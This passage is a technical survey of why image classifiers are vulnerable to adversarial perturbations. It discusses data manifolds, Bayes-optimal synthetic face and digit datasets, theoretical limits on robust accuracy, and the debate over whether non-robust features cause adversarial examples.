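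On the smaller images, the error rate was 87.14% under the pixel attack and 5.2% under the on-manifold attack. Distances in latent space and pixel space are not comparable, so Kindermans and Staats checked whether the on-manifold attack was too small by trying nine sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest. The table gives the most damaging. Larger steps did less harm because they often turned a difficult curve into an easier one. The images misclassified under the on-manifold attack were on average closer to the true boundary than typical images, though not as close as ordinary test errors.

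For this task, training on 66 million images made the network accurate on the manifold, even under attack, but left it with almost no robustness to attacks off the manifold. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' result and extends it to a training set more than a thousand times larger than their 40,000 images.

### Why training on noise helped

If adversarial examples succeed because they leave the training distribution, one remedy is to widen that distribution. Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the pixels of their training images, which they describe as inflating the manifold around the clean images. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on difficult curves, like ordinary test errors.

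The balloon picture is slightly misleading, because practically no noisy training image lies as close as 0.15 to its original. With 3,600 pixels, noise of this strength has a typical length of 0.08 × 60 = 4.8. The shape of the boundary provides the protection at short distances. By the half-space formula for flat boundaries, the nearest error is more than 0.15 away once the error rate under this noise falls below about 3%. A network trained on millions of clearly labelled curves can plausibly reach that rate. Photographs are harder to classify, and the CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise had a far higher error rate on noisy test images.

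The formula also helps to explain an apparent conflict with Stutz and colleagues' own experiments, in which training on random perturbations was ineffective. Their perturbations changed each pixel by at most 0.3, so the standard deviation was also at most 0.3. The attack had the same limit per pixel, but the sign of each change could be chosen, and its Euclidean length could reach 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 (ignoring the limits on pixel values). Moving a flat boundary that far away would require an error rate under noise corresponding to 28 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. The attack on Squiggles, by contrast, was less than two standard deviations long.

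Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to scale indefinitely. Doubling the side of an image quadruples the number of pixels, so an attack that changes each pixel by the same amount has twice the Euclidean length. With noise training, accuracy under attacks of that length, 0.30, was 88.52%. This was lower than on the small images, even though the larger images were easier to classify without an attack. The volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the perturbation, and covering it takes more data.

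Noise training also did not confine the attack to the manifold. The perturbations that still worked were concentrated around meaningful parts of the curve, such as the crossing. But when Kindermans and Staats split them into a part along the manifold and a part off it, the off-manifold part caused most of the effect.

### The shape of hidden representations

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and the representations of many images also form a manifold. If this manifold is rough, a slight change to the image can move its representation a long way. In *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020) looked for a link between smoothness, accuracy and robustness on MNIST digits.

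They measured smoothness through the covariance matrix of a layer's activations. Its eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, are the variances of the representations along perpendicular directions. If the nth eigenvalue is proportional to n^(−α), the exponent α describes how quickly the variance falls off. With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A small α means many minor directions carry variance, so the layer preserves fine details of the image. The idea comes from recordings of the visual cortex of mice, where α is slightly above 1. The same work includes a theorem that the manifold of responses must be fractal if α is below 1 + 2/d, where d is the dimension of the set of stimuli.

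Jiang and colleagues trained each layer with its own fixed, random classifier instead of passing errors back from the end of the network, which let them measure accuracy at every layer. The exponent α, estimated from the ten largest eigenvalues, was below 1 in the first layer and rose with depth. Accuracy on unmodified digits improved up to the second layer and then fell slightly while α kept rising, so smoother representations were not always more accurate.

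They then perturbed the input to each layer. As Gaussian noise became stronger, accuracy and the exponent α fell together, and in the first three layers the relationship was almost exactly linear. Under FGSM, the relationship was not monotonic, and the same α could correspond to two different accuracies. The deeper layers, where α was higher, kept more of their accuracy under both kinds of perturbation.

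These results are only correlations. Jiang and colleagues calculated α from the perturbed representations, so the strength of the perturbation affected both quantities. Noise adds variance in minor directions and can lower α by itself, whether or not roughness causes errors. They also perturbed each layer's own input, which weakens the comparison between layers because the same nominal strength may be a large change to one layer's input and a small change to another's.

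Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the geometry deliberately. They trained a network one layer at a time with a loss that has two parts. One part is the usual classification loss, and the other is

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right|,$$

where d_F measures the squared distances between representations of images from different classes and d_B those between images from the same class. Here α is a target ratio, slightly above 1, and has nothing to do with the exponent. The loss penalises a layer whenever its ratio departs from the target.

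With three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the method was about as accurate as conventional training on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell more slowly as FGSM attacks or Gaussian noise became stronger, particularly in the deeper layers. The eigenvalues followed two successive power laws, and in the second the variance fell off faster than in the conventionally trained network. This fits the idea that variance in minor directions makes a network fragile.

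Ren and colleagues controlled the distances between representations, so their experiment is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But their network was also trained layer by layer, unlike the conventional one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distances. Tests with FGSM and Gaussian noise also do not establish robustness to PGD.

### Classes left out of training

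A network's hidden features might also be judged by its outputs on a class it wasn't trained on. In *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences*, Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas (2022) trained classifiers on all but one class of a dataset, tested them only on images of the missing class, and repeated this for each class. If a network's features are general, it should give similar outputs for all images of the missing class. For example, a network trained on bears and zebras but not pandas might classify every panda as roughly 60% bear and 39% zebra.

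Their first measure is the spread of these answers around their average, so a lower value means a more consistent response. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the spread from 0.63 to 0.43 in a residual network and from 0.53 to 0.32 in LeNet, a small early design. Among undefended networks, LeNet had a lower spread than most of the deeper ones. Because the missing class is deliberately outside the training distribution, the test measures a kind of fit that ordinary test error does not.

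To connect this with attacks, they correlated the spread for each of the ten classes with the average length of the adversarial perturbations of its images, separately for each network. All 60 combinations of network and attack gave a negative correlation, meaning that classes with more consistent answers tended to have longer perturbations. For PGD on the residual network, the correlation was −0.76. With only ten classes per network, however, only 11 of the 60 correlations were significant at the 5% level. The correlations also don't show whether better features cause robustness, since some other property of a class, such as how distinctive its images are, could produce both.

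The second measure compares the answers of a network that never saw the class with those of a network that did. A lower value is supposed to indicate more general features, but most of the measure's correlations with perturbation length were positive, so less general features went with longer perturbations. The reported effect of label smoothing, a defence that trains a network to be less certain of its answers, also reversed between versions of the work. In the earlier version, *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki, 2019), label smoothing lowered the measure in all eight CIFAR-10 networks, but in the 2022 results it raised the measure in all eight.

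## Image datasets whose best possible classifier is known

A network trained on photographs may be vulnerable because its training went wrong, or because no accurate classifier for those photographs is robust. Experiments on photographs cannot separate the two explanations, since nobody knows the Bayes-optimal (best possible) classifier for them. The concentric spheres have a known optimal classifier, but they are not images. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) built datasets of realistic faces and digits for which a computer can evaluate the optimal classifier exactly. They checked whether that classifier is robust and whether trained networks find it.

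### Faces and digits drawn from a known density

Richardson and Weiss began with real images: CelebA faces, sorted by attributes such as smiling or not smiling, and MNIST digits. To each class they fitted a density model called a mixture of factor analysers. A single factor analyser describes a small, nearly flat patch of the data manifold and generates an image as

$$x = \mu + Az + \eta.$$

Here μ is the patch's average image, and z is a vector of independent standard normal variables (10 for faces, 6 for digits). The columns of A are the directions in which the patch's images vary, and η is a small amount of independent noise on every pixel. Each patch is thus a Gaussian that is wide in a few directions and very thin in all the others. Each image is drawn from a randomly chosen patch, and the many patches together can follow a curved manifold. The digit models had 25 patches per class,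 and the face models had one patch per thousand training images.

Such a model describes real faces only approximately, but this does not affect the experiment, because Richardson and Weiss trained and tested only on images sampled from the fitted models. They therefore knew the exact density of each class, p₁(x) and p₂(x). When the two classes are equally common, the Bayes-optimal classifier picks the one with the higher density at x. Many generative models produce sharper images but provide no efficient way to compute these densities.

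The datasets cover 12 face tasks and 3 digit tasks (telling 0 from 6, 2 from 7, and 4 from 5). In every task, the optimal classifier was right on nearly 100% of the images.

### When the best rule is robust

The first theorem of Richardson and Weiss covers the simplest case, two Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every direction and means a distance D apart. The optimal boundary is the plane halfway between the means. If σ is much smaller than D, almost every point is about D/2 from that plane, so a perturbation must be at least about that long to change its label.

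Their second theorem extends the result to mixtures of factor analysers that meet a symmetry condition. All patches must have the same noise variance σ², and their matrices A must have the same singular values, so every patch is equally spread out, though possibly in different directions. Let d be the smallest distance between the flat subspace of any patch in one class and that of any patch in the other. As σ approaches zero, the optimal classifier becomes robust, for almost all images, to every perturbation shorter than d/2.

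When the noise is small, the log density of a patch at x depends almost entirely on the squared distance from x to the patch's subspace, divided by 2σ². The other large term depends on the variances and cancels because they match. The optimal rule therefore assigns each image to the class with the nearest subspace. An image lies almost exactly on a subspace of its own class and at least d from every subspace of the other. A perturbation of length δ changes each distance by at most δ, so the nearest class stays the same if δ is below d/2. The proof also assumes that the patches within a class are well separated, so that one patch accounts for nearly all of the density at any image.

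The number of pixels does not appear in either theorem, so high dimension alone does not make adversarial examples inevitable. This is consistent with the bound that Fawzi and colleagues proved for smooth generators, because a mixture jumps from one patch to another and so is not smooth.

### Why unequal variances bring the boundary close

The situation is different when one class varies much less than the other in some direction. Let t be an image's position along that direction, and suppose class 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation σ₁ = 0.01, while class 2 has mean 2 and standard deviation σ₂. If σ₂ is also 0.01, the boundary lies halfway between the means, at t = 1.

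Now let σ₂ be 1. At t = 0.05, an image is five standard deviations from the mean of class 1, which makes it extremely improbable under that class. It is also unusual for class 2, but the density of class 2 there is about 400 times higher, so the optimal label is already class 2. The boundary lies where the two densities are equal:

$$\frac{t^2}{2\sigma_1^2}-\frac{(t-2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}=\ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}.$$

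The solutions are t ≈ 0.036 and t ≈ −0.037. A step of less than 0.04 therefore changes the label of any class 1 image, although the class means are 2 apart and the optimal rule errs on only about 0.2% of unmodified images. Making class 1 thinner moves the boundary even closer.

Richardson and Weiss proved more generally that if the smallest variance of one Gaussian class tends to zero while the other class varies in every direction, almost every point of the first class comes arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. Their third theorem applies this to mixtures in which each Gaussian of one class has a suitably broad counterpart in the other.

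Each dataset had two versions, made to test the theory. In the symmetric version, the pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in every patch. In the asymmetric version, each class also had one "outlier" component, centred near the average image, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 on every pixel. For male and female faces, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to change the optimal classifier's output was 3.3 on the symmetric data and 0.9 on the asymmetric data. For the digits 0 and 6, it was 3.0 and 0.5.

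A model with no density error can thus be vulnerable, which contradicts the broadest form of the hypothesis. However, whether the altered images are adversarial examples depends on what determines the true label. A person still sees a male face, but under the asymmetric distribution the altered image is more likely to belong to the female class, so the optimal classifier is right to change its answer. Richardson and Weiss count any change of prediction as a successful attack, whereas *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) measures robustness relative to a base classifier that supplies the labels. If that base classifier is Bayes-optimal, minimising a combination of standard and adversarial error also yields a Bayes-optimal classifier, and accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

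### Networks trained on the symmetric images

An accurate and robust rule exists for the symmetric data, so the distribution cannot explain why a network trained on it is vulnerable. Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network and two kinds of support vector machine (SVM) on each of the 15 tasks. An SVM is a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A linear SVM has a flat boundary, while an RBF SVM can have a curved one because it compares each image with training images and gives nearby ones more weight.

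The attacks set no limit on the length of a perturbation. They searched for a short one that changed a correct answer, and the table gives the average length over successful attacks. For faces, perturbations shorter than about 1.5 were almost invisible, and those around 3 changed the picture noticeably.

| Task | Optimal rule | Network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
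| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

In all 15 tasks, the network classified 98% to 100% of test images correctly but was easier to fool than the optimal rule. The gap in robustness was much wider for faces than for digits. On the "smiling" task, both were 100% accurate, but the perturbation needed to change the network's output was about a quarter as long as the one needed to change the optimal rule's.

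These networks had almost no error on test images from the same distribution as their training images, but they failed on images outside it. In this experiment, a change in prediction is also a fair measure of error, because the optimal classifier for the distribution would normally still give the original label at a distance of 0.86.

More data did not remove the defect. Richardson and Weiss generated fresh images during training and found no significant improvement in robustness with up to a million of them. Wider networks, deeper networks and longer training did not help either. The result agrees with the one from Squiggles, where 66 million curves produced an accurate network with almost no robustness to pixel attacks. (Theories of why robust learning might need more data belong with the discussion of sample size.)

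The RBF SVM learned a far more robust rule from the same images, so the images contained enough information to learn one. It was also less accurate than the network on most face tasks, scoring 96% on "smiling" and 86% on "brown hair". Ranking these classifiers by test error would put a more vulnerable one above it. Low accuracy does not make a classifier robust either. Richardson and Weiss trained the same types of classifier on pairs of real CIFAR-10 classes, and the RBF SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the network and more robust. The linear SVM was 25% less accurate than the RBF SVM and the most vulnerable of the three.

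A wide margin is not sufficient for robustness. The linear SVM classified every test image in the 15 synthetic tasks correctly, but the optimal boundary is curved, and the SVM's flat boundaries passed very close to the images.

Richardson and Weiss tried TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a parameter that sets how much weight robustness gets relative to accuracy. Only one of the settings they tried gave a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than both the optimal rule and the RBF SVM. A rule that is both robust and accurate exists for these data, so the training method caused the loss of accuracy. The next section discusses why gradient descent arrives at a vulnerable rule in the first place.

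### How far the result carries

The synthetic images are somewhat blurred and lack the fine detail of real photographs. To see how much this matters, Richardson and Weiss trained networks on synthetic faces and tested them on real ones. These networks were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real faces (85.6% against 89.5% for "smiling"). Richardson and Weiss also trained all three kinds of classifier on real CelebA images for five attributes. The network and the linear SVM were again vulnerable, and the RBF SVM was again harder to fool. But no one can compute the optimal rule for real faces, so this comparison cannot show how much of the vulnerability was avoidable.

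The symmetric data may also be unusually hard for a network because the images have very little noise off the manifold, as the second theorem requires, and so contain almost no information about how to label points there.

The networks came from a software library for testing attacks and were small by current standards, the deepest having about 20 layers. The 15 networks and the variations on them failed, but this does not prove that every architecture would.

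The robustness figures for the RBF SVM are less reliable than those for the network. On the eyeglasses task, the SVM classified every test image correctly, but the attack failed on 22% of them even with no limit on perturbation size. These failures reflect weaknesses of the attack, because an unlimited perturbation can always turn an image into one of the opposite class. The average perturbation lengths also exclude these images. Richardson and Weiss found similar lengths when they repeated some of the experiments with a stronger attack, but the SVM could still be less robust than reported. The network's vulnerability is not in doubt, because the attack found perturbations that demonstrate it.

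### Changing the images but not the task

Whereas the face experiments varied how the classes are spread out, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixel values of existing datasets while keeping the pictures recognisable. They trained and tested each network on images altered in the same way. Unlike augmentation, this creates no gap between the training and test distributions, so any change in robustness comes from the images themselves.

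A reversible change to the images cannot affect the lowest possible error, since a classifier could undo it before classifying. But it can change the distances between images, and robust accuracy depends on those distances. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly over an n-dimensional cube, with each coordinate between 0 and 1. Suppose the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half. An attacker can then change the classification only of points whose first coordinate is within ε of one half. These make up a fraction 2ε of all points, or about 6.3% at a budget of 8/255.

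Now rearrange the points reversibly so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds n/2. The best rule still makes no errors on unmodified points. Ding and colleagues prove that an attacker can flip at least

$$1-\frac{1}{4n\varepsilon^2}$$

of them, which is about 92% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The actual share is close to 100%. The sum has a standard deviation of 16 around n/2, and the attacker can move it by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.

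For MNIST, Ding and colleagues used smoothing. They averaged each pixel with its neighbours and kept the larger of the average and the original value, which gives the digits soft grey edges. For CIFAR-10, they used saturation, which pushes every value x away from the middle of the scale:

$$\hat{x}=\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

Level p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. At p = 4, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72, and at p = 8 it becomes 0.83. At infinite p, every value becomes 0 or 1. Levels below 2 pull values towards 0.5 and make the image greyer.

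On each version they trained one network in the standard way and another adversarially with PGD. Smoothing left standard accuracy on MNIST at 99.0% or more. At a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell steadily from 95.1% on the original digits to 83.1% on the smoothest. Rounding all pixels to black or white raised robust accuracy to 98.1%. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

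| Saturation level | Standard training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greyer) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original images and level 16, standard accuracy fell by about two points, while robust accuracy rose by 36 points. At the strongest saturation, the images had lost so much information that standard accuracy was nearly 15 points lower, yet robust accuracy was still close to its highest value. Test error is therefore a poor guide to how much robustness adversarial training can achieve on a dataset. The experiment doesn't measure how vulnerable normally trained networks were on each version of the dataset.

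Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, showed a similar contrast. Reducing the images to outlines lowered standard accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3% but raised robust accuracy after adversarial training from 65.3% to 86.6%. On CIFAR-10, brightness changes like those between different cameras noticeably changed the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks but hardly affected the accuracy of networks trained in the standard way.

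### Why saturated images are easier to defend

Ding and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that an attacker who must produce valid pixel values has less room to change saturated values, because they lie near the ends of the scale. But when the attack was allowed to go beyond the valid range, robust accuracy hardly changed, falling from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated CIFAR-10.

Saturation also moves images of different classes further apart, and this distance correlated with robust accuracy. To test the effect of distance separately, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and the black-and-white digits until their distances between classes matched those of smoothed digits. At the same distance, robust accuracy was 91.3% on smoothed digits, 94.6% on the original ones and 98.6% on the black-and-white ones. Distance between classes therefore explains at most part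 of the differences in robust accuracy, and Ding and colleagues did not claim to have explained the rest.

For the most saturated images, simple arithmetic explains much of the robustness. Thresholding, which Ford and colleagues suspected in the adversarially trained MNIST network, undoes any perturbation too small to push a value across the midpoint. In ordinary 8-bit images, the values closest to the midpoint are 127 and 128 out of 255. At saturation level 8 they become about 0.375 and 0.625, so a change of 8/255 cannot push any value across. If inputs were first rounded to 0 or 1, a network with standard training on the rounded images would therefore keep its 80.3% accuracy under every permitted attack. Adversarial training reached between 78.1% and 79.9% from level 8 upwards, close to what rounding would give. The same argument covers the black-and-white digits, whose values were still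 more than 0.3 from the midpoint after the contrast had been reduced. It does not explain the gradual changes at lower saturation or under smoothing.

The argument also shows that the effect of a given perturbation budget depends on the dataset. A budget of 8/255 can be enough to erase useful detail in a grey image but may erase none in a black-and-white one.

### Limits that the data impose on every classifier

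Robust accuracy might be low because no classifier could do better on the data. If two images with different labels are so close that an attacker could turn both into the same picture, no classifier can be right about both under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) showed how to calculate the resulting limit on robust accuracy for two classes.

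For a finite dataset, the minimum number of errors under attack equals the largest number of such pairs that can be chosen without using any image twice. If that number is 10 for a collection of 100 images, 50 in each class, every classifier gets at least 10 images wrong under attack, and a theorem about matchings guarantees that some classifier gets exactly 10 wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues proved the corresponding result for general distributions using optimal transport, which pairs up two distributions so that the total penalty over the pairs is as small as possible.

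They compared this limit with robustly trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap between the networks and the limit widened as the perturbation budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to more than two classes, where considering pairs of images is no longer enough. With three equally common images from three classes, a classifier that answers partly at random can be right half the time if an attacker can confuse any two of the images but not all three. If the attacker can turn all three into the same picture, the classifier can be right at most a third of the time. Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fell short of the limit by much more with many classes than with two.

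Much of these networks' vulnerability is therefore not forced by the finite set of images used to compute the limit. But the true limit for the distribution may be lower, because new images from it could fall between existing ones and create more conflicts.

These limits depend on how close the classes are and have no direct link to ordinary test error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) contrasts its own bounds of this kind with earlier ones that derive vulnerability from nonzero test error, as the bound for the concentric spheres does.

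Perfect knowledge of the distribution would not make the best robust rule easy to find, either. The Bayes-optimal rule follows directly from the distribution, but *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) proves that finding the best robust rule is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method probably does not exist. The two rules can differ, and Bhagoji and colleagues found that for pairs of Gaussians the best rule under attack changes with the size of the allowed perturbation. The difference is often small, and *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which the two boundaries lie close together. On the symmetric faces and digits, the Bayes-optimal rule is robust, so this difficulty did not arise for the networks there.

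### A disputed ceiling for CIFAR-10

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) calculated a much lower limit, 67.49%, for certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier provably labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so by this estimate little room for improvement remains.

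Zhang and Sun argue that robust training requires a classifier to give an image's label to all of its neighbours. Near a class boundary, neighbours receive conflicting labels. Zhang and Sun model this with a convolution, which spreads each image's probability evenly over its neighbourhood, and prove that the blurred distribution has a Bayes error at least as large as the original's. On Chan and Moons, two artificial datasets, a perturbation budget of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66% and from 8.54% to 9.24%, respectively. Chan consists of points in the plane. To obtain the ceiling on robust accuracy, they also count images from the blurred distribution as errors if they lie too close to a class boundary.

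The certified networks all scored below the calculated limits. On Moons, the network reached 84.24%, and the limit was 85.72%. This result is encouraging, but current methods could also score below an incorrect limit.

The calculation for CIFAR-10 has two weaknesses. First, Zhang and Sun had to estimate the density of each class by adding up smooth bumps placed around the available images. Such estimates are very uncertain in 3,072 dimensions, and bumps that are too wide make the classes appear to overlap more than they do. Second, the formula blurs the images evenly over their neighbourhoods, whereas an attack changes each original image in the worst way, so the limit can be too strict. For example, if two equally common classes are each concentrated almost at a single point on a line, with the points 2.5ε apart, a boundary halfway between them withstands every perturbation up to ε. No robustness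 error is unavoidable in this case, but the formula gives an irreducible error of about 25% because part of the blurred mass lies close to the boundary.

By contrast, measurements by Prescott and colleagues imply that concentration alone would permit robust accuracy near 94% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a budget four times as large. That figure does not account for ambiguous labels or for conflicts between particular images. Results for other budgets cannot settle this disagreement. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), for example, cites a certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10, but for a Euclidean budget of 0.141. Changing every value by 2/255 moves an image about three times that distance.

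Zhang and Sun discuss the objection that the classes in real datasets are well separated, which would lower the Bayes error and raise the ceiling on accuracy. They reply that taking and compressing a photograph destroys information, and that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they were asked to relabel. Such disagreement limits accuracy with or without an attacker, but it explains only a small part of the error that Zhang and Sun calculate. They put the ordinary Bayes errors of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 between 3.1% and 5.2%, and most of the remaining error comes from the blurring.

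## Networks that fit the data with fragile features

The networks that Richardson and Weiss trained on synthetic faces were vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and high test error cannot explain why. The strongest rival view is that a good fit itself causes the vulnerability, because standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a tiny change can reverse. Another explanation is that many rules fit the data equally well, and gradient descent tends to select a vulnerable one.

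### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the rival view a precise form. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ in the permitted set Δ:

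$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,]>0 \quad\text{(useful)},\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0\quad\text{(robustly useful)}.$$

A feature can be both predictive and fragile, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image is 0.005 higher than average in one class and 0.005 lower in the other, and also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single value is almost useless for predicting the class. Averaging all the values shrinks the random variation to 0.0018, and the sign of the average (measured from the overall mean) then gives the right class for 99.7% of images. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move the average by 0.031, six times the signal, and reverse almost every answer. More training images would only make it easier for a network to find this feature.

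### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person. They started with a 50-layer residual network trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation that made the network assign the image to that class. The perturbation's Euclidean length was at most 0.5, which is about 2/255 per value if spread evenly. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture of a cat might carry the label "deer". They trained a new network on these images alone, without adversarial training, and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

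In one version, they picked the target class at random, so what a person sees in an image is almost unrelated to its label. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled deer and every deer was labeled dog. The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learned from it would call clean cats deer at test time and score close to zero.

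Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They allowed perturbations of length 3 on these larger images. The table gives accuracy on unmodified test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and given its label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
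| Perturbed towards the next class and given its label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The network trained on next-class labels gave the true class for 43.7% of the test images and the next class for only 16.2%, even though every training image looked like one class and was labeled as the next.

Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. In the next-class version, the new network assigned 5.8% of test images to their true class and 65.5% to the next class. Perturbations from a robust network apparently contained few useful patterns, so the new network learned the visible content instead. The original result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, where accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with next-class targets.

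The perturbations therefore carried class information that also applied to new photographs. If they had depended only on accidents of one training sample, a network trained on them would have learned nothing useful for clean images. This is strong evidence that overfitting does not explain these perturbations.

Shared features could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often, after ordinary training, by perturbations made for the original network.

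### Removing the fragile features

If fragile features cause vulnerability, standard training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues approximated such images using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in that network's last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Features that the robust network used were about as predictive as before, while other features came mostly from the unrelated image and had little connection with the label.

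The table compares standard training on these rebuilt images with three alternatives, including a control whose images were rebuilt using a normally trained network. Robust accuracy is measured on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust, 0.25 | Robust, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
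| Standard, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Rebuilding images with the robust network lowered standard accuracy by about ten points and raised robust accuracy at 0.25 by more than 40 points. Ranking the two networks by test error would again give the wrong order of robustness. Standard training can evidently produce a moderately robust network given suitable data, although here the data got their properties from earlier adversarial training.

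A distribution gap accounts for part of the remaining shortfall. When the training images were rebuilt starting from random noise, the network's robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 was 62.5% on new images rebuilt the same way and 48.3% on ordinary test images. The network was thus more vulnerable to perturbations on images that differed from its training images, as the hypothesis predicts for an augmentation gap.

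### Objections to the relabelling result

Three replies in the journal *Distill* challenged the interpretation of the relabelling experiment. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that perturbing a cat towards "deer" might add faint traces of the features people use to recognise deer. He estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets, which leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. The objection is weaker for the next-class version, where any faint traces of the target class compete with much stronger visible features that point to the wrong class.

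In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unmodified images that all had wrong labels, and it still generalised to the original test set. He argued that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. If so, the second network may recover part of what the first one had learned, whether or not that knowledge consists of fragile features. But when the targets are random, the labels have no connection to the unmodified images, so the information must still have entered through the perturbations.

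Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructing adversarial examples that reflect flaws in the classifier rather than any property of the data distribution. According to Ilyas and colleagues, these perturbations do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not work on clean images. They accept the counterexample and claim only that fragile features are one cause of vulnerability.

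Neither side measured what share of ordinary adversarial examples has each cause, and the dispute has continued. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another cause. In superposition, a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

The definition of a fragile feature also has a gap. Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, with observing that a robust, useful feature can be added to a fragile, useless one. The sum still correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse it through the useless part. A classifier that relies on such a sum is vulnerable even though nothing fragile in the data helps it predict.

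### Directions in which the data never vary

The simplest case of such a sum is a linear classifier whose inputs include 10,000 coordinates that are zero in every example. Suppose random initialisation left each of these with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The other coordinates contain the useful signal and give a certain input a score of +1, which is the right label. The 10,000 weights add nothing to this score because each one multiplies a zero.

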